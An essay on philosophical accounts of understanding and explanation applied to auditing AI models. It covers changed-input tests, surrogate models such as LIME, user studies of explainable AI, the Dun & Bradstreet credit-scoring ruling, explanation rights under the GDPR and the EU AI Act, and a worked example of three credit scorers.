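Khalifa denies that understanding involves any special ability. In his 2017 book he argues that understanding why something happens is just scientific knowledge of an explanation. De Regt and Höhl, in their review *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, describe a theory on which understanding comes in degrees. The lowest degree requires only believing an explanation that is at least approximately true. People understand better as they grasp more of the factors that explain the outcome and how these fit together, or as their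 grasp becomes more like scientific knowledge. Scientists acquire such knowledge by comparing rival explanations, so someone who has only an expert's word for an explanation does not yet have scientific understanding.

De Regt and Höhl reply with the case of a student who believes her professor's explanation of an electric circuit but can't say what would happen if a resistor replaced one of the LEDs. They conclude that answering what-if questions is a special ability that goes beyond believing or even knowing an explanation.

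A student who knows that carbon dioxide warms the Earth may be in the same position. She may not know that doubling the gas a second time would warm the planet about as much as the first doubling did, or that adding nitrogen would not have the same effect, because nitrogen absorbs hardly any of the heat radiation that the Earth gives off. It seems right to say that she knows what causes the warming but doesn't yet understand it.

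Khalifa answers that nobody can believe an explanation without having the concept of explanation, and that having the concept already involves being able to answer what-if questions. De Regt and Höhl find this too strong. Both positions seem partly right in the case of the climate student. She knows that carbon dioxide is a cause of warming, so she also knows that the Earth would be cooler with less of it in the air and can answer at least one what-if question. But this gives her little understanding, and she would be near the bottom of Khalifa's own scale.

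An examiner who followed Khalifa and one who followed de Regt could therefore set much the same exam. They would differ more over how a candidate reached her answers. Omar ruled out a rival explanation of the scores by changing the college as well as the work experience. Another auditor might hold exactly the same beliefs because she read them in the company's documentation. On Khalifa's theory, she deserves less credit than Omar, which seems sensible in an audit, where the company has an interest in what it puts in its documentation.

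### Shadows that explain heights

De Regt holds that the shadow can explain the height in some contexts, and it is easy to think of one. Suppose a town orders a pole whose shadow will just reach the steps of the town hall at a certain hour on the day of the annual fair, and the builder calculates the height from that. If a visitor asks why the pole is exactly 12 metres high, a good answer will mention the shadow.

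But Woodward's account can accept this answer. The height depended on the builder's plan for the shadow, which existed before the pole did. If she had planned a longer shadow, she would have built a taller pole. The shadow that falls on the ground today still has no effect on the height, since changing that shadow with a board leaves the pole as tall as before. If someone asks why you think the pole is 12 metres high, you might answer that its shadow is 20 metres long, but this gives your reason for believing the height without explaining what made the pole that high.

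*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests how the causal account can allow for context. Its main claim is that several familiar features of explanation emerge from how conversation works, together with a minimal assumption that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence, which are typically causal. If so, de Regt is right that context affects which explanation people should give. But context would only select among dependences that exist, so it could not make the pole depend on its shadow.

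Khalifa was puzzled that de Regt defended the shadow as an explanation of the flagpole's height. He pointed out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that de Regt's criterion for understanding a phenomenon does not imply that an intelligible theory explains everything that follows from it. De Regt could have used some other theory to identify the explanation and kept his own criteria for judging whether it gives anyone understanding. That would suit the causal accounts well, since Woodward's tests would show that the height explains the shadow, and de Regt and Dieks's criterion would show whether people can reason with that explanation.

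De Regt also holds that some good explanations are not causal, though this is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes how magnets and fluids, though physically very different, behave alike near certain critical points. Physicists explain the likeness by showing that most of the physical details make no difference there, and several philosophers consider this explanation non-causal. A simpler candidate comes from arithmetic. A caretaker cannot set out 23 chairs in several equal rows with more than one chair in each, because 23 is a prime number, and being prime is not a physical cause.

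What-if questions still apply to the chairs, since with 24 the caretaker could have made four rows of six. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) considers the hypothesis that all explanations, causal or not, work by giving information about what depends on what. If it holds, Woodward's what-if questions apply to all explanations, but his interventions apply only to some, since nobody can intervene to stop 23 from being prime. De Regt's point is therefore a good objection to the claim that all understanding is causal. It has less force against a causal account of how an AI model's output depends on its input, because people can change the input and see how the output changes.

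### Inputs are things people can set

Omar's way of working fits Woodward's definition of an intervention unusually well. When he changes the college on an application and resubmits it, he alone determines that entry. The model receives only the application, so what he types can affect the score only through the entry. Because he chooses the changes himself, they aren't correlated with the applicants' other strengths. Anyone free to submit inputs to a model has this control, while researchers who study whether smoking causes cancer have nothing like it.

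A changed-input test therefore requires causal knowledge. Suppose someone can say, for a wide range of applications, how the score will change when a stated entry changes and the others stay the same. She can then correctly answer Woodward's what-if questions about the score, as he, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require of people who understand. She doesn't need to have seen the model's inner workings, just as the groundskeeper doesn't need a theory of light to find out that shortening the pole shortens the shadow.

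So a person who can reliably predict a model's output when the input is changed also grasps causes, because they know what the output depends on. The predictive and causal accounts can still disagree about whether predicting ordinary cases is enough for understanding, and about whether a person must know what happens between the input and the output.

If the company's system also records how often a person has applied, each resubmission changes two things at once, and Omar may attribute an effect of the second attempt to the college. A language model raises another difficulty because it can give different replies to the same text. But on Woodward's account, a cause need only change the probability of an effect, so an auditor can ask how often a reply would appear after the text is changed.

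Causal knowledge of a model may also hold for only some inputs. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, stresses that in a neural network the effect of changing one part of the input depends on all the other parts. Work experience might affect the score a lot if the applicant has a degree and not at all otherwise. Someone who has learned how the score responds for graduates then knows something causal about graduates' applications, but may be wrong about everyone else's.

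Finally, attending the college helps people to get a high score, because the college sends them on the placement, but writing its name on the form does not. The entry on the form is like the barometer, in that it goes along with the high score because both have the same source. Omar's experiments show what the model does with an application. An applicant deciding whether to enrol also needs to know what the college does for its students, which Omar can't find out by altering forms.

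When Ruth predicts the score of an ordinary application, she is still predicting from causes, because the entries on the application produce its score. If the applications she saw had mixed every college with every length of experience, her rule about the college would have failed early on and she would have had to find a better one. Her record is therefore stronger evidence the more varied the applications were. But many of the questions in an audit are about changed inputs, such as whether a woman would have scored higher if she had been a man. Her record can't be used to answer these unless the relevant entries happened to vary independently in the ordinary cases.

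### Knowing every answer by heart

Suppose a hiring model scores applicants on a form with only ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 ways to fill in the form, and a clerk has memorised the score for each. She will pass any observational test, and any changed-input test too, because she can recall the scores for the two forms and compare them. By the argument about changed inputs, she has causal knowledge of the model, yet many people would hesitate to say that she understands it.

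One reason to hesitate is that she may not have noticed anything general. Suppose the fourth question never affects the score. Then there are 512 pairs of forms that differ only in the answer to that question, and the two forms in each pair get the same score. She knows all of these scores, but she doesn't know that the question makes no difference until she has compared the pairs. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could say that she can draw each inference separately but hasn't yet drawn the most useful one. De Regt and Dieks could say that she recognises every consequence of the model without recognising which are characteristic.

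Hempel would have had a stricter objection. Páez quotes his remark that laws are not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data", and the clerk has only the data, without even a summary. But Woodward does not require explanations to include laws. The clerk's list correctly gives the effect each change would have, so it is hard to see how Woodward could deny that it contains explanations, even if they are very shallow.

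A person who has memorised only some of the answers is much worse off. Hitchcock and Woodward discuss a formula that is right at scattered points and wrong everywhere between them. They compare it to a broken watch, which is right twice a day, and deny that it explains anything. Someone who has memorised the scores of 300 past applicants has no grounds for predicting the score when an entry changes, unless the altered form is among the 300.

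Nobody can do what the clerk does for a realistic model, because there are too many possible inputs. A form with a hundred yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than 10^30 ways, and a language model accepts far more texts than that. So a person who does well on a wide range of changed inputs she has never seen must have found something general to go on. In practice, the danger is that she has memorised the test, which could happen if the examiner reuses old questions or makes new ones from a few templates. The obvious remedy is to write fresh questions.

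Even the perfect clerk does not know how the model gets from the form to the score, so if the company retrains the model tomorrow, she can't tell which of her 1,024 answers will still be correct. Hitchcock and Woodward think that the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to bring in factors that it had left in the background. Newton's laws, for instance, also cover a fall on Mars because they include the planet's mass, which Galileo's law of falling bodies leaves out. The clerk's list similarly leaves out the model's parameters, and a person who knew how the score depends on them could answer questions that the clerk cannot.

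An auditor can do without this deeper knowledge if she only has to determine how the current model treats a limited range of forms and has tested that range well. She has more reason to want it if the model will change, or if it accepts so many inputs that her tests cover very few of them.

But knowing more about the internals would not be enough. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that Woodward's account always favours the most detailed explanation, because more detail lets us answer more what-if questions. Woodward disputes this, but neural networks show why the objection matters. Páez reports that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher think we can explain why a network classified an image as it did by listing all its weights (the parameters on the connections between its neurons), the image and the rule for picking a class. Páez replies that nobody can understand how such a list relates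 to the image's features. He also says that nobody can verify the weights, which seems wrong, since developers can read them.

If the clerk also memorised the weights, she could in principle calculate the effect of any change to them, but she couldn't foresee it without doing the calculation. Anyone who asks auditors to grasp a model's internals must therefore want a description of them that people can reason with, which is what de Regt and Dieks asked of a theory.

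## People asked to predict a classifier

People can reason with a description of an AI model only if the description suits them. Khalili and Páez both use de Regt's work as a guide to what people need. Khalili asks what users should know before they act on a model's decisions, and Páez asks how anyone could tell whether they know it. Páez's question leads to experiments in which researchers ask people to predict the output of a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories such as "hire" and "reject".

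### What users need to know

Khalili's interest in understanding is partly moral. He argues that opaque AI suits people who do not care about the reasons for decisions that affect their lives, because anyone who insisted on hearing the reasons first would get in its way. He thinks people who stop asking for reasons fail to develop practical wisdom. The argument applies only to systems that help make decisions. Khalili accepts that people can drive cars or watch LED screens for good purposes without knowing how they work.

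He keeps the idea from de Regt's criterion that understanding is qualitative. Users can understand a network without following its computations, for example by learning which causes matter, looking at a diagram of the main mechanism, or comparing the system with one they already know. He likens methods of explaining AI to PV thinking and the bag model, which gave scientists something simple to reason with.

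One of Khalili's examples is a dating app in the TV series *Black Mirror* that pairs people up and sets a date when each relationship must end. When users ask why, it replies only that everything happens for a reason. Khalili would want it to tell a user, for instance, that she and her partner disagree about where to live and how many children to have, and that similar couples have not settled such disagreements amicably. She could then decide whether to take the app's advice.

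But this explanation would be just as easy to follow if it were false. The app might really have judged the couple by how quickly they answered each other's messages, and she would then be reasoning from the wrong factor. Requiring the explanation to be qualitative doesn't rule this out. Khalili also says that people understand a hiring system when they can explore how it assesses their characteristics. That is more promising, because someone who can try out changes might catch a false explanation.

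Páez thinks people show that they understand a system by using it successfully. They can reason about what would happen if things were different, and they may be able to repair the system, improve it, profit from it or game it. He does not think there is a single measure of success, because people need different things from a model.

However, people can use a classifier successfully with either predictive recognition or a causal grasp of it. A recruitment agency paid for each high-scoring candidate could do well by putting forward graduates of Ruth's college, knowing only what Ruth knows. To advise a candidate on how to raise her score, the agency would need Omar's knowledge.

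In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argued in 2019 that knowing which outputs go with which inputs is not enough for understanding. People who know only this trust the model as they would a reliable oracle. The patterns they have noticed may also fail on future data, a problem computer scientists call dataset shift. He concluded that understanding even a single decision takes some grasp of the model as a whole.

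He also thought that people who tinker with a model, changing its settings and watching the output, can form only generalisations with a very weak basis, and that true counterfactual reasoning has to come from knowledge of how the model works. This would count against Omar. Yet the same paper describes tinkering as an obvious source of causal knowledge, and the ability to steer a system into a desired state as a sign of understanding.

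The two remarks are compatible if tinkering is a way to begin. Omar has good evidence that the college makes no difference to applications like those he altered, but much weaker evidence about unusual ones. A theory of how the model works might help him with those, but he would have to test it too.

### Explaining a model with a simpler one

Páez thinks surrogate models are the best way to help people grasp a model as a whole. One common type is the decision tree, a branching series of questions that leads to an output. A user can follow the branches for her own case, then change one of her answers to see what the output would have been.

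No surrogate is completely faithful to the model it imitates. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who says that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be the same as that model, and nobody would need the original.

Critics have used this to object to surrogates in general. A surrogate computes its answers differently from the network, and its answers sometimes differ. The reasons it gives for the network's decisions may therefore be plausible but have little to do with what produced them. People would then wrongly believe they understood the network.

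Defenders of surrogates reply that scientists use false models all the time. The simple gas law treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract one another, but students still learn something about gases from it. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Idealisations make a model simple enough to use, and they can also show what is unimportant. Because the gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules, students can learn from it that this attraction makes hardly any difference at ordinary pressures.

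An idealisation may even leave out something important to make another pattern easier to see. Vampire bats feed neighbours that have failed to find blood, and biologists explain this with a model in which an infinite population of bats reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove the complications of sexual reproduction and limited numbers, so biologists can see how bats that return the favour benefit from sharing in the long run.

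A widely used method called LIME works in a similar way, but explains one decision at a time. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "cat", LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different parts greyed out and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. Parts of the picture that hardly affected the label get a weight of zero. In a well-known example, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This explanation was correct even though the network did not calculate a simple weighted sum, and a developer could infer from it that the classifier would mislabel a husky standing in snow.

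Páez defends surrogates along the same lines. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" and adds that a surrogate must be "causal enough" for a user to understand how its parts depend on one another. Some users, such as scientists, may need a detailed map of causes, while others may manage with a small decision tree and tolerate some spurious correlations.

The comparison with science is a good answer to the claim that surrogates can never give understanding, but it does not show that a particular surrogate does. Physicists trust the gas law because they have measured gases and know roughly where it fails. Páez accepts that surrogates need something similar, and says they should be as faithful as possible, with their limits fully disclosed.

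The evidence for a surrogate also has to be the right kind. Suppose nearly all the applicants with long work experience went to Ruth's college, and the company has two surrogates for its hiring model. One bases the score on the college and the other on work experience. Each agrees with the model on 95 out of 100 ordinary applications, so this test gives no reason to prefer one. But if the model relies on work experience, the college surrogate will start to disagree with it when someone changes only the college on a few dozen forms.

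In effect, the company has given its surrogates an observational test and then a changed-input test. LIME has an advantage here because its method alters inputs, although Páez points out that its results can vary from one sampling to the next. For an auditor, "causal enough" should mean that the surrogate is right about the changes she asks about. If she has to find out whether the model discriminates against women, she can't accept a spurious correlation between sex and score.

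Páez gives an example that avoids the problem. Letham and colleagues developed a short list of if-then rules, simple enough for doctors to use, for estimating a patient's risk of stroke. It performed about as well as several more complex models trained on the same data. Because the list was learned from the data and not built to imitate another model, a hospital could use it instead of an opaque model. Each estimate would then come directly from the rules, so there would be no hidden decision to rationalise.

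### Testing explanations on people

If understanding shows in performance, researchers can measure it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* complained in 2017 that researchers were mostly relying on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". It recommended experiments in which people do the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of explanations. Where that is too expensive, it suggested giving lay people a simplified task, such as forward simulation (an observational test) or counterfactual simulation (a changed-input test).

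Researchers can also use a stand-in measure, such as the size of a decision tree, instead of testing people. According to the paper, this is reasonable once human experiments have shown that the stand-in is a good one. Researchers have often skipped those experiments. Páez cites a 2021 survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 included a user study.

Páez also describes one of the earlier experiments, which Huysmans and colleagues published in 2011. They gave 51 graduate business students credit-scoring problems, with the model laid out as a table, a decision tree or a set of rules. The students who used tables were the most accurate, the fastest and the most confident. This result is useful when choosing the form of a surrogate. But the students had very simple models that they could read in full, so the results do not show whether a readable surrogate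 helps people understand an opaque model.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, on classifiers for text and for tables of data. People tried to predict the classifiers' outputs in two kinds of simulation test. The researchers found very few cases with clear evidence that an explanation helped. LIME made it easier to predict classifiers that worked on tables, and a method that used prototypes, or representative examples, helped in the counterfactual tests.

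LIME may have done better with tables because every row has the same columns. Someone who learns that income counted heavily for one person can look at income again for the next. A word that counted heavily in one film review may not appear in the next.

The participants also rated the explanations, but *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that the ratings did not predict how much an explanation would help. Trout and de Regt would have expected this, since both hold that feeling you understand something does not show that you do. A company that asks customers whether an explanation satisfied them therefore learns little about whether they can use it.

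Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that counted most towards a network's classification of it. In their online study, which compared separate groups of participants, the maps helped people learn about some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but seemed to help them very little in predicting its output for new images.

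Suppose a person learns from several maps that the network reacts to saddles when it labels a picture "horse". She still doesn't know what it will do with a picture of a saddle hanging on a fence, or of a horse without a saddle, because she doesn't know how much the saddle counts compared with everything else in the picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues concluded that researchers should look beyond explanations of single cases.

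The maps therefore gave people very little on the predictive account, but they did give them something on the causal account, because if a network is sensitive to a feature, removing that feature will sometimes change the output. A developer could use that knowledge without being able to forecast many outputs. For example, she could collect pictures of horses without saddles and check how the network handles them.

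### Naming the factor without predicting the advice

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured the two abilities separately. Their setting was a system that advises people who manage their own diabetes. They compared explanations that gave a rule with explanations that gave an example, and compared both with no explanation.

According to Páez, participants had to identify the factor that had decided the system's advice in a given situation and predict its advice in new ones. The examples, which he describes as counterfactuals, improved neither ability. The rules helped people identify the decisive factor but did not help them predict the system's advice in new situations.

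A user can know which factor decided one recommendation and still be unable to predict the next. Suppose the system recommends less insulin than usual, and the user is given the rule that it does so because she plans more than half an hour of exercise. She can name the factor that decided today's advice. Tomorrow she plans an hour of exercise but will also eat a much larger meal than usual. The rule doesn't cover how the system weighs exercise against food, so she may not be able to predict the dose it will recommend.

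On the predictive account, the rules did not improve participants' understanding of the system, at least as far as this test could measure it. People who hold a causal account can credit the rules with a small improvement. If exercise decided the advice, the advice might have been different with little or no exercise, and a participant who realises this can answer a what-if question. But like the student who knows only that carbon dioxide warms the Earth, she can't answer many such questions.

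The result also roughly fits Barman and colleagues' view that people can answer why-questions without being able to say what would happen if something were different, since naming the factor answers a simple why-question. Páez similarly thinks that people given explanations of single decisions know what caused the output without understanding why that cause produced it, and he takes their difficulty in predicting new cases as evidence.

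But participants may have been able to name the decisive factor without understanding how it affected the advice. Páez describes this measure as a test of recall, and a rule that mentions exercise gives participants the answer to remember. If the measure tested only recall, the experiment separated memory from prediction. A test with changed inputs would have been more informative. For instance, the researchers could have asked whether the advice would have been the same if the user had planned only ten minutes of exercise. Answering that requires a grasp of the rule, so participants who had only memorised the word "exercise" would have had to guess.

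People may also have predicted new advice quite well from the system's earlier advice alone, leaving the rules little to add. If explanations made no difference to prediction, people could still have predicted either well or badly.

According to Páez, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman suggests that counterfactuals often disappoint because they help only when people can draw a reasonable generalisation from them. For example, if a driver learns that she would have had the cheapest car insurance if she had driven less at night, she can predict her friend's rate from this only if she can guess whether the same limit on night driving applies to other drivers.

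People do make such guesses, and they are often wrong. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, using 200 participants and two simple models that people can in principle read directly. The explanations were accurate, so any mistakes came from how people interpreted them. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for one of the models: its structure, a picture of how it divided up the possible inputs, counterfactuals and feature scores. For each kind, participants judged one statement about something the explanation showed and another about something it left open.

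With all four kinds of explanation, people found it easier to recognise what they had been told than to notice what was missing. Feature scores and pictures were the easiest to understand, but they also misled people the most. Participants who misread an explanation tended to be overconfident. In the insurance example, the driver might conclude that night driving is the most important factor in her rate, but a counterfactual only describes a change that would be enough to alter the result.

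These findings are a problem for anyone who judges explanations by how easily people draw conclusions from them. De Regt and Dieks can reply that a person recognises a consequence only if they are right that it is one. To judge intelligibility, an observer therefore has to check whether people's answers are correct, and not just how quickly and confidently they give them. This includes answers to questions that the explanation leaves open, where the correct answer is that the explanation doesn't settle the matter.

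### Flats with too many bathrooms

Auditors also need to notice when a model is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether making a model easier to follow helps people do this. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model gave prices rather than categories, so it was not strictly a classifier, but the researchers measured how well people could predict its output in the same way.

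In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people, recruited online, to one of four versions of the model or to a group with no model. Two versions used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other two used eight features. In each pair, one version was "clear", showing how much each feature added to the price, and the other showed only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and all four versions gave the same predictions after rounding, so any difference in what people did must have come from how the researchers presented the model.

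Participants practised on ten flats and then saw twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. Participants who noticed the error should have given estimates well below the model's.

A simplified example shows why a model like this goes wrong. Suppose it adds $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and subtracts $200,000. It would price a 700-square-foot, one-bedroom flat with one bathroom at $800,000. With three bathrooms in the same space, the predicted price would be $1.4 million, but hardly anyone would pay an extra $600,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat.

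As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected, people who saw the clear model with two features predicted it best. But on ordinary flats they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the opaque model with eight features, even though the model was more accurate than the participants. On the unusual flats, people who saw a clear model were less likely to correct its mistakes than people who saw only its predictions.
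Presenting the model in a way that made it easier to predict therefore did not help people correct its mistakes.

The researchers compared groups, so this does not mean that the individuals who predicted best were the worst at catching mistakes. The participants were members of the public, not trained auditors, and the study included only two unusual flats. But the main findings held in a second experiment, in which the researchers scaled the prices down to levels typical of the whole United States.

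The other two experiments suggest a reason. In the third, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with clear models corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers returned to the original procedure but showed some participants a note identifying the unusual flats. The disadvantage of the clear models essentially disappeared in this group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information in the clear models had distracted people from the flats. They went back to the first two experiments and found that people who saw all eight features and their weights had done worst, including at predicting the model.

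On the predictive account, people who saw the clear model with two features understood it better than the others. But they could have multiplied and added the numbers in front of them, and de Regt and Dieks ask for recognition without exact calculation. On the causal account, their understanding would rank at least as high, because they had all they needed to work out how the prediction would change with another bathroom or a larger floor area. On either account, they were in a good position to understand the model, but this did not help them notice its mistakes.

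That is less surprising than it sounds, because the two accounts are about understanding the model, and to catch its mistakes a person has to compare its predictions with a rough idea of what flats are worth. Someone can know exactly how a model treats bathrooms and have no idea what buyers will pay for them. Similarly, the chemists could reason easily with caloric theory without noticing that it was false.

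One might still expect understanding the model to help, since people who know that it adds the same amount for every bathroom can guess which flats it will overprice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had considered this before the experiment, but they had also considered that people might follow a model more readily when they could see how it reached its predictions, so they did not predict which presentation would be best for catching mistakes. The fourth experiment suggests that people shown the clear models had the knowledge they needed but failed to notice when to use it.

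An auditor of a hiring model could learn from the third experiment and judge some applicants herself before looking at their scores. She should include unusual applicants, such as a graduate of Ruth's college who missed the placement. Such applicants are rare in ordinary data, as are flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms, so a good record on ordinary cases is little evidence of how the model will score unusual applicants.

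## A refused phone contract: credit scores, the law and audits by explanation

Someone who applies for credit often sees only the result, whereas the people who priced flats could at least see the model's predictions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. It did so because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

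CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the assessment worked. The firm replied that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had complied, although it had told CK nothing new. She sued again, and the court in Vienna asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the firm had to tell her. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

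Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. This explanation was easy to follow but of little use to her. If the data were her age, sex and address, she still wouldn't know whether her address had raised or lowered her score, so she couldn't predict another person's score or say what would have changed her own. The explanation may also have been untrue. The score the firm sent her showed very good credit standing, but according to the assessment behind the refusal, she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

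### Neither a formula nor every step

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a purely automated decision significantly affects them. This right can also apply when a company only supplies a score, as Dun & Bradstreet did for the phone company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 Court of Justice ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give someone a contract.

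An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought that CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the firm had used, and the firm could not use the system's complexity as an excuse for failing to give one.

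The reason for rejecting the formula is close to de Regt and Dieks's reason for asking for recognition without exact calculation. People can't see what follows from a formula they can't reason with. The judges objected only to complex formulas. Nearly anyone can use a simple one, such as "We approve you if your income is at least as large as your debt."

The Court also suggested something closer to the causal accounts. It said the judges in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. That answers a what-if question, and it suits the Court's stated purpose for the right, which is to let people put their point of view and contest the decision. If CK learns that a different address would have got her the contract, she can object that her address doesn't show whether she pays her bills. Being able to forecast other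 customers' scores would not help her nearly as much.

But one such answer leaves much unknown, as it did for the driver with the car insurance. The company also chooses which variation to mention, so it could leave out the one that would embarrass it.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, which de Regt and Dieks's criterion for intelligibility does not. The Court said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the one it had reported to CK.

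Rao (2025) argues in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation simpler than a model must give a different output from the model for some input. Rudin made much the same point about surrogate models. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same output for every input. Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error.

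This is not a serious problem for the Court, because CK has no right to an explanation in Rao's sense, which is a small replica of the whole model. The sentence "with 5,000 euros more income, you would have had the contract" can be exactly true of a model of any complexity, because it describes the result for only one other input. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler and still accurate if it only has to cover a limited region of inputs. But CK then learns only about applications like hers, and an auditor who has to judge how the firm treats everyone needs more.

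### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a second right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the systems in Annex III include some that companies use to recruit staff and assess creditworthiness.

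The new right differs from the GDPR's in two ways. The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, which in CK's case would be the phone company rather than the firm that built the score. The decision also need not be purely automated, so the right can help someone whose loan a bank clerk refused after looking at a score. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still have to use the GDPR. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that the older right may limit the new one's practical effect.

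The wording does not settle what kind of understanding the explanation should give. The "role" of a system sounds causal, since the obvious way to describe it is to say whether the clerk would have decided differently without the score. "Main elements" could mean just a list of factors. A bank that wrote "we considered your income, your debts and your address" might claim to have given the main elements, but the customer would know about as much as CK did.

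Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who use and oversee a system rather than the people it judges. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market, to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that include, among other things, the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

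These are different abilities. Interpreting a score correctly might take only a rough idea of what scores the system usually gives. Noticing an anomaly also takes some idea of the right answer. The experiments with New York flats showed that people who can see how a model works may still miss its mistakes, so meeting Article 13 would not be enough to satisfy Article 14.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For credit scoring and recruitment, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not move Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave before the change.

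So the right to an explanation began 16 months before the rule that should give deployers the information needed to provide one. It is also doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. Under another provision that the European Parliament and Council amended, the Act binds operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this limit also applies to Article 86, and every system in use today predates December 2027. A company could also argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

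For now, somebody in CK's position should rely on the GDPR. That may change too, because the legislative package that included the Omnibus also proposes amending the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the proposed amendments as still under negotiation.

### Three scorers

How much an explanation would have to reveal depends on how the scorer could work. Suppose there are three simple scorers. Scorer A subtracts an applicant's debt from her income and approves her if the result is at least 0. Scorer B approves everyone from the North district and nobody from the South. Scorer C doubles the applicant's income, subtracts the sum of her income and debt, and, like A, approves her if the result is at least 0.

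An auditor receives this file of past applicants, with incomes and debts in thousands of euros.

| Applicant | District | Income | Debt | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | North | 50 | 20 | 50 − 20 = 30, approve | approve | 100 − 70 = 30, approve |
| Jonas | North | 40 | 40 | 40 − 40 = 0, approve | approve | 80 − 80 = 0, approve |
| Mira | South | 30 | 40 | 30 − 40 = −10, refuse | refuse | 60 − 70 = −10, refuse |
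| Felix | South | 25 | 60 | 25 − 60 = −35, refuse | refuse | 50 − 85 = −35, refuse |

The three scorers agree about everyone. If new applicants follow the same pattern, an auditor who understands only scorer A will pass an observational test on any of the three. She could correctly predict B's decisions from incomes and debts for years, until a solvent person from the South applied.

In a changed-input test, she doesn't have to wait for that applicant. She takes Mira's form and changes only the district, from South to North. Scorers A and C still refuse Mira, but B now approves her. Raising Mira's income to 45 and leaving her in the South also distinguishes B from the other two, because A and C then approve her and B still refuses her.

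No change to the form can separate A from C, because twice the income minus the sum of income and debt always equals the income minus the debt. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to interfere with the calculation. Suppose she removes the step in C that adds income and debt, so that it contributes 0. Mira's result becomes 60 − 0 = 60, and C approves her. Scorer A has no such step and still refuses her. Someone who thought C worked like A would have predicted a refusal from both scorers, and would have failed this internal-intervention test after passing every other test.

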